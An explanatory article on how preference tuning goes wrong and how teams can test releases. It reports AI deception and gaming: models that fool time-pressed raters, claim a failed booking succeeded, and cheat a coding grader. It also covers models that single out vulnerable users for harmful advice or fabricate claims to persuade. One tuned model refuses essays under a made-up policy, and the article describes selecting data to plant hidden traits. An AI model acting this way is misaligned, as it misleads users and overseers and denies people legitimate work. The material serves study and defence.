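Tact is harder to separate because it affects the wording of an answer, and a grader can mistake kindness for agreement. Anthropic's criteria help because its classifier looked at whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. A reply that gently names the main flaw in a business plan meets all four criteria, but one that omits the flaw doesn't, however cool and formal its tone.

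The grader should therefore score content and tone separately. To score content, the team can list the most serious faults in a weak piece of work in advance and check whether the answer mentions them. The content score should count for more, because in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's decisions better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least.

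Nobody can write down the right answer to a personal dispute, so the team can describe the same conflict to the model from each person's side. If the model tells both people they did nothing wrong, it flattered at least one of them.

### The test: four comparisons that can stop a release

Before tuning, the team should measure the reward gap on prompts that contain a mistake. If the reward has several parts, it should measure the gap for each part and for the whole at the weights it will use in training. After tuning, it should run all four kinds of test on the old and new versions. The new version has to be the complete one, with every change combined and with the system prompt and memory that users will get. A hypothetical result for the stated-opinion test might look like this:

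| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong answer when the user has no opinion | 8% | 8% |
| Gives the wrong answer when the user suggests it | 12% | 24% |
| Gives the right answer when the user suggests it | 95% | 97% |

An ordinary accuracy test would show no change, but a user's wrong suggestion now raises the error rate by 16 points, compared with 4 before. A repair that brought the 16 points back down but also cut the 97% in the last row to 85% would have made the model too inclined to disagree with users.

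The prompts should cover personal advice as well as facts, and some conversations should run for many turns, with a user who keeps insisting. The team should report scores for each turn and each subject, because averages hide failures that appear only late in a conversation or only in some subjects. It should also run narrower tests when a problem seems confined to one area, since the OLMo model that praised nonsensical physics questions hardly changed on general sycophancy tests.

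A clear increase on any of the four tests should stop the release, mainly because the ordinary signals can't be relied on to do so. Users may rate the worse model higher, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave a favourable A/B test more weight than the doubts of some testers. If the team sets a limit before it sees the results, favourable ratings can't outweigh it. Waiting for complaints is a poor alternative for a widely used product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and they had the faulty model for several days even though OpenAI reacted quickly.

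One objection to these tests is that they are imprecise and could block a good update. Researchers don't agree on how to define sycophancy, and an AI grader may be sycophantic too. The team can avoid deciding how much agreement is ideal by limiting how far the score may rise above the current model's, instead of setting an absolute limit. People should also read the conversations behind a failed test before the team discards the update, since what looks like more sycophancy may be tact.

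Expert testers also need the power to delay a release. If several of them report that a model feels wrong, the team should ask for the conversations behind that impression, turn them into prompts and run them on both the old and new versions. This would have taken OpenAI a few days at most, and it would have given the team a measure of the testers' concerns to weigh against the A/B test results.

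## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality. The reward applied only under that personality's instruction, whereas the faulty GPT-4o update had changed the model for everyone at once. The habit still spread to users who had never chosen the personality, and then to the next model.

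### Tracing a word to a reward

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked the investigators to include it. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

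The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found the words concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt described the model as a nerdy, playful mentor and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

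The system prompt alone might have caused this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring these words in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of answer and the datasets were independent, it would favour these words in 16 or more of the 21 about 1.3% of the time.

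### Two ways for the habit to travel

A reward for Nerdy answers can change other answers too, because a network uses the same weights in every context. An update that makes goblins more likely under one system prompt can make them more likely under others. In theory, the reward should change only Nerdy answers, because the formula for the ideal tuned policy applies to each prompt separately and the system prompt is part of the prompt.

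OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Hardly anyone would notice such a rise if mentions were very rare to begin with. For example, if mentions tripled in both conditions, they might go from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, but only from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

The habit can also pass from one model to the next through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT examples for its successor, which then learns the habit by imitation, even if tuning no longer rewards it. If tuning does still reward it, the rate rises from a higher starting point. Suppose 0.1% of answers contain a goblin and each round of tuning multiplies the odds by 5. The first model's rate rises to 0.5%. After its own round of tuning, the second model's rate reaches 2.4% if it started from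 the first one's answers, compared with 0.5% if it started from clean data.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the goblin habit. The model's SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a further search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as habitual words. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but its answers still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did.

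OpenAI had retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the prompt that led to most of these mentions, but it did not retrain the model. For future models, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its account includes no results from a model trained after both changes.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appeared twice in the published prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted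 the goblins back.

### How much OpenAI's evidence proves

There is good evidence that the reward encouraged goblins in Nerdy answers, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence that the habit spread from those answers is weaker, because two rates that rise together may have a common cause, such as another reward that favours whimsical language in every context. Ruling this out would require training two copies of the model that differ only in the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so the reward may have strengthened an existing habit.

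The goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT examples show that the habit could have spread through reused data, but measuring how much of it spread that way would also require training a second model on filtered data.

OpenAI doesn't publish absolute rates either, so a rise of 175% could start from a very low rate. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that about an hour of testing in basic single-turn chats produced no mention of goblins. That sample is too small to contradict OpenAI's figures, but it suggests that the word was rare outside particular settings.

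### Goblins taught under one system prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on much smaller models. Bhalla and colleagues had introduced the goblin habit to test repairs, whereas this group wanted to know where the habit would spread. They told Qwen3-4B to mention a goblin in its answers to 10,000 ordinary requests, and kept the answers that did. They then used SFT to teach the habit to copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each copy under a single system prompt and tested it under many others.

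How much the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the researchers instead trained it under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit appeared almost entirely under the training prompt.

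Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context. Training under a prompt close to that persona changes the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under an unusual role mostly changes its behaviour in that role. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and compared each average with the one for no system prompt. Across 120 trained models and four habits, habits spread less when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation between this distance and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

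By this explanation, Nerdy training alone should have had little effect on other answers. A further experiment suggests what could have made the effect larger. The researchers first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt, then taught it again under one of three system prompts. The table gives the average share of answers that mention goblins.

| Training | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
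|---|---|---|
| First stage only, no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage hardly affected answers under other prompts on its own, but in a model that already had the habit, it raised the rate under those prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Reused answers could have had a similar effect in OpenAI's models by teaching them to mention goblins in ordinary contexts before another round of Nerdy training. Nobody has tested this on the GPT-5 models.

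The goblin experiments used imitation, whereas OpenAI's case began with a reward. To study a rewarded habit, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on coding problems whose grader the model could fool by supplying its own test function. They used a single system prompt describing an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to other contexts, and an instruction against it may not stop it.

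The proposed remedy is a second KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers under the default prompt close to what they were before training. In the Qwen goblin experiment, it cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without reducing them under the training prompt. In the coding experiment, it cut cheating to at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after training without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but left accuracy at 40.7%. The accuracy figures varied considerably between runs, so the evidence that the second penalty reduces cheating is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't reduce accuracy.

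### Training for warmth

Training a model to change its style can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer tone while keeping their meaning and facts. They used SFT to train five models on the rewritten answers, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

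Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The range in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above these averages. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief.

Ordinary tests detected almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Other work has found that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, and that the damage is smaller when the warm replies in the training data are addressed to disagreeable users.

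To check whether any retraining would have done the same harm, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. These controls make warmth the most likely cause. However, the two sets of answers may have differed in other ways, and the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

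The experiment used imitation, so it doesn't prove that preference tuning for warmth also makes models less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could if raters reward warmth over correctness.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

OpenAI could find the goblins in its data by searching for the word, but a word search won't reveal every trait. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

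Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether ordinary prose can transmit a trait too. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. An AI judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a model that had not been told to love the animal.

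The first copy chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the second, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Even when the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences disparaging them, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

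Preference pairs can carry hidden traits as well. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, take an ordinary preference dataset and an instruction s, such as one to answer in Spanish. They score each pair by how much the instruction strengthens a teacher model's preference for the chosen answer:

score = [log P(y_c|s,x) − log P(y_r|s,x)] − [log P(y_c|x) − log P(y_r|x)]

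If the chosen answer leads by 2.1 with the instruction and 2.0 without it, the score is 0.1. Such a pair has no visible connection to Spanish and barely favours it. But when the researchers trained a student on only the highest-scoring pairs, the small effects added up and the student answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also worked when the teacher and student came from different model families.

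More worrying traits can be passed on in the same way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. DPO increased the trait more with these pairs than with a random selection. In both studies, the researchers chose the pairs on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

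Researchers disagree about how robust the number experiments are. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a lightweight training method that adjusts small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at medium matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on the system prompt. One model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 0.9% under another. Later experiments, which tuned the learning rate for each matrix size and used up to a million examples, showed transfer at every size and with full training. The effect therefore depends on the training set-up, but a team can't assume that full training prevents it.

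### The test: count words, compare rewards and search the data

A team should run the old and new models on the same large set of ordinary prompts and compare how many answers contain each word or short phrase. If a word appears in a answers before tuning and b answers after, the ratio and its approximate 95% interval are

(b/a)·exp(±1.96·√(1/a + 1/b))

The formula suits rare words and one answer per prompt. The table uses invented counts for "goblin".

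| Prompts | Answers with the word, before | After | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 | 33 | 2.75 | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 to 29 |

The larger sample shows a 175% rise, and its interval rules out the possibility that the rate stayed the same. The smaller sample has a slightly higher ratio, but it can't establish a rise because the true rate could have fallen by two thirds. If the team samples several answers per prompt, it should calculate the difference for each prompt and base the interval on those differences, as Gisler and colleagues did with their 50 questions.

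Comparing every word produces false alarms. By chance, about 0.3% of unchanged words would show a shift as statistically strong as the one in the first row, which is roughly 135 words in a vocabulary of 50,000. The team should therefore treat the words found in the first comparison as candidates and test them again on new prompts. Counting related words together, such as the names of all creatures, makes a real change easier to detect. Someone also has to read the answers, because some mentions of frogs will be relevant to the prompt.

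For each word that passes the second comparison, the team should look for a reward that favours it. For each part of the reward and each dataset, the team can compare the scores of answers to the same prompt with and without the word. Counterfactual pairs, as in the audit of a reward model, give a cleaner comparison than existing answers.

A team that rewarded a style under one instruction should repeat the word counts with no system prompt, with a generic one and with other personalities. It should also test accuracy outside the trained condition, including on questions from users who are upset or mistaken, where warmth training reduced accuracy most. If a habit appears where nobody rewarded it, the team can repeat the training without the suspect reward to check whether that reward is the cause.

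Before reusing a model's answers as training data, the team should search them for the suspect words, though this won't find a hidden trait. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, go further by comparing the text embeddings of suspect and clean answers and looking for the topic that best matches the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't. So a team should record which model wrote each answer and under which system prompt, and test that model directly for unwanted traits.

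A team can release a model with a harmless verbal habit, but should not release one that has lost accuracy outside the trained condition. In either case, the team should keep the model's answers out of the next model's training data until it finds the cause, and check whether any model already in training has been trained on them.

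## Answers that persuade raters without being correct

Raters can't mark down a mistake they miss. If a wrong answer convinces them, their label rewards whatever made it convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a model. Raters approved more of the model's answers after tuning, but hardly any more of the answers were correct.

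### Three minutes to check an answer

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and most people would need around 15 minutes to read that much, so raters had to skim and rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average.

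The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students. They earned more for correct verdicts and judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had been tuned.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept, measured here on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

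| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If accuracy stayed exactly the same, these figures imply that all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Adding the approval rate to the raters' error rate counts each approved wrong answer twice and each right answer once. With accuracy unchanged, the share of approved wrong answers therefore grew by half the increase in that sum. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for the entire gain in approval. For reading with the task-specific reward, it is 10.8 points, which is more than the gain, so raters must also have approved fewer right answers.

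The raters worked at least as hard when judging the tuned model. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions, and they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

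Before tuning, the reading model's errors were often easy to notice. It invented irrelevant evidence, or began by arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other. The tuned model still invented evidence, but it was relevant and sometimes included precise statistics. Its arguments were consistent, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

The tuned programs avoided the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters resorted to a few simple tests, all of which incorrect programs often passed.

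The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs using the model's activations. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the preference-tuned model.

### A challenge to the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the training with the original code. Reward again rose without accuracy rising, and they found a likely reason. During reinforcement learning, the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as insufficient to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded.

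Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used a newer Llama model, and prompted for reasoning before the answer. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The original result therefore depended on the model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

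According to the rebuttal, the original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters can't check everything either. That is true of much rating work, but their paper did not mention it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, test the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

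The false-acceptance rates remain valid measurements of the models that people judged, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The original study also covered only two tasks, with one time limit for each and yes-or-no verdicts. Its clearest lesson is that when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to tell whether an answer is right, training can only make answers sound more correct.

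### Harm aimed at a few users

The rebuttal accepts that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead people, especially when the feedback comes from users. Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, but a user's messages reveal a lot about the person who will judge the answer.

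The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the kind of signal OpenAI had added to GPT-4o's reward. Other language models played the users. The training method, KTO, resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users disliked being told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

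In another setting, users told the model about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made most users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement to give in. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without such hints.

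As with the Nerdy system prompt, the clues about the user are part of the prompt, so the ideal tuned policy can treat these users differently. How common these users are affects how quickly the model learns to do so, but doesn't change the ideal policy.

The average over all users can improve even while this happens. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 3% of conversations before tuning, whoever the user is. After tuning, it does so in 80% of conversations with the vulnerable 2% of users and in 1% of conversations with everyone else. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.6%, so a report that gave only this rate would make the model look safer.

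Public benchmarks did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but removed little of the harm. Using an AI judge to discard harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and began using deception to talk users out of the trip.

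The same behaviours appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice, or how strongly.

### Newer evidence

Later work supports the general pattern under different conditions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds became more common in a simulated marketplace. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that what made chatbots more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate.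 For example, asking GPT-4o to use more information made it more persuasive but left only 62% of its claims accurate. Because that was an effect of the prompt, it doesn't show that preference tuning causes the trade-off.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to persuade. A Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger Qwen model played a juror. The reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one to more than six per trial over 100 training steps. The prosecutor had the full list of evidence, so missing information can't explain the increase.

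Fabrication and logical argument were both among the strategies most strongly associated with a change of belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Later versions of the model were worse at recognising that fabricated claims had no support, so not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable strategies, a little SFT on honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own.

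The experiment is an extreme case because the prosecutor earned a reward for any conviction, whether or not the evidence justified it. The same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so the exact figures depend on that model's judgement.

### AI judges have their own blind spots

AI judges don't have the time limit that human raters do, but models can still learn to get high scores from them without giving better answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then tuned models against them. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the models reached nearly perfect training scores, but their scores from the larger judge eventually fell, which is the familiar sign of overoptimisation.

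With judges that reasoned before scoring, the larger judge's scores kept rising too. The researchers then read the answers of one of the tuned models, a Llama 3.1 8B, and found them worthless. When asked for a short essay on personal habits, it refused, invented a policy against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The larger judge kept scoring such answers highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

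Anyone reading those essays would have rejected them at once. People and AI judges are wrong about different answers, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Even with an independent AI judge, the main safeguard against overoptimisation, a person therefore needs to read a sample of the winning answers.

A second AI model can help a judge by criticising an answer before the judge rules on it. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic lowered the false-acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points on code and logic problems, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. But this worked for only three of five combinations of models. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the criticism instead of summarising it. The experiment tested only the judge's verdicts, without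 training a model on them.

### Poor judgement as a cause

Asking several raters about each answer can help correct hasty verdicts, but it makes the label worse when a typical rater is more likely than not to accept a wrong answer. Suppose three raters judge independently and all have the same chance of accepting any wrong answer. If that chance is 41%, the reading task's rate before tuning, a majority accepts 37% of wrong answers. If it is 65%, the rate after tuning, a majority accepts 72%.

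Raters may also understand their own choices poorly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two answers and explain why. On some trials, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many defended the rejected answer. Written justifications are therefore poor evidence that a rater judged carefully, though this doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong. The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

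Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, barely detects bad labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. With half the labels swapped, best-of-n sampling was no better than picking an answer at random, yet the reward model's scores still rose with n. Errors on close calls did much more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones, and tired or hurried raters are most likely to make mistakes on close calls.

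Raters can disagree for several reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer questions on which they have no settled view, or form one on the spot from whatever they notice. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts therefore depended on which raters were included, but the change doesn't show which verdicts were right. A team can detect unstable answers by repeating some items in a later session, rewording others and randomising the order. These checks won't reveal raters who consistently interpret "helpful" differently, so the team also has to ask raters how they understood the instructions.

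Working conditions could shift many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, proposed an audit for this. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the average preference becomes

p = p₀ + f·δ

where p₀ is the preference without strain. With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, p is 0.53. The corresponding change in reward is about 0.12, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that kind of answer by 3.3. More labels collected under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Raters who share a vendor and a schedule also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are worth only about 48 independent ones.

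The audit checks whether raters' preferences drift with time on task, breaks and recent exposure to distressing prompts, after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and model version. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation, which is a different fault from accepting factual errors. They have no direct evidence of this in preference rating yet, and rely on reports of strain among content moderators. Companies that employ raters already have the session records needed to test this.

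### The test: compare the change in approval with the change in accuracy

A team needs tasks with known answers that are hard enough for raters to make mistakes. Raters judge answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which is which, under the time limit and with the reference material they would have in ordinary work. No one should see the same question twice. In this invented example, each version of the model answers the same 400 questions:

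| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 240 (60%) | 248 (62%) |
| Correct answers approved | 204 (85%) | 223 (90%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 56 of 160 (35%) | 85 of 152 (56%) |
| All answers approved | 260 (65%) | 308 (77%) |

Approval rose by 12 points but accuracy by only 2. A gap like this can be harmless, since clearer explanations can help raters recognise correct answers, but here 29 of the 48 extra approvals went to wrong answers. The false-acceptance rate rose by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the team should also calculate this rate on the questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

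The next step is to repeat the comparison for different types of user, putting the kind of personal detail that real users reveal into the prompt. People from each group should do the judging where possible. The rows below average out to the totals above:

| What the user reveals | Share of users | Accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks answers independently | 70% | 60% → 63% | 65% → 76% |
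| New to the subject | 28% | 60% → 61% | 65% → 79% |
| Trusts the assistant completely | 2% | 60% → 35% | 65% → 95% |

The smallest group gets much worse answers than the others but likes its answers the most. A random sample of 400 conversations would include only about eight from this group, so the team should test a few hundred conversations from every group and weight the results afterwards. The team can also repeat a question, changing only the description of the user, to see whether the model's answers depend on who is asking.

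No list of groups will be complete, and Williams and colleagues warn that a test on prompts from outside training can miss behaviour that depends on clues in the training conversations. So the team should also read the training conversations with the highest rewards, especially those where an AI judge rates the answer as harmful or where the user could not have known what the model did, as with the failed booking.

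The team should stop the release if false acceptance clearly rises or if accuracy clearly falls for any group. It should first check that the policy, the reward model and the raters all had the information needed to recognise a correct answer. If they did, the team can give some raters much more time on the same answers. If their false-acceptance rate drops, haste was part of the cause, and the team should collect new labels under the longer time limit. The team can also place questions with known answers throughout a shift to see whether the rate climbs as raters tire. If extra time makes no difference, the team should give raters better tools, such as a critic that has passed the same test, or reward correctness wherever a program can verify it.

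## Loss of variety in a tuned model's answers

Most of the tests so far score answers one at a time, so a model that gives everyone the same good answer would pass. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a method for making answers more varied, a language model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. No single choice of rock is a mistake, but anyone who plays repeatedly will notice the pattern. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the model settles on its most common answer, the mode. Unlike the goblin habit, which added something to a model's answers, mode collapse removes most of the possible answers.

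### Better summaries, but more alike

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the training had not covered. RLHF beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF.

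To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 1 the model uses its own probabilities unchanged. They used three measures:

- Wording: the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length.
- Meaning: 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' text embeddings.
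- Logic: how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other instead of implying each other, according to a classifier.

RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but hardly changed the measure of logical variety. It also made summaries of different posts more alike, though by much less. Best-of-16, which generates 16 summaries and keeps the one that the same reward model scores highest, didn't make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect.

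Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although in theory it should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. A team therefore can't assume that a larger β will prevent the loss. They also found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

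### Raters prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, they will favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

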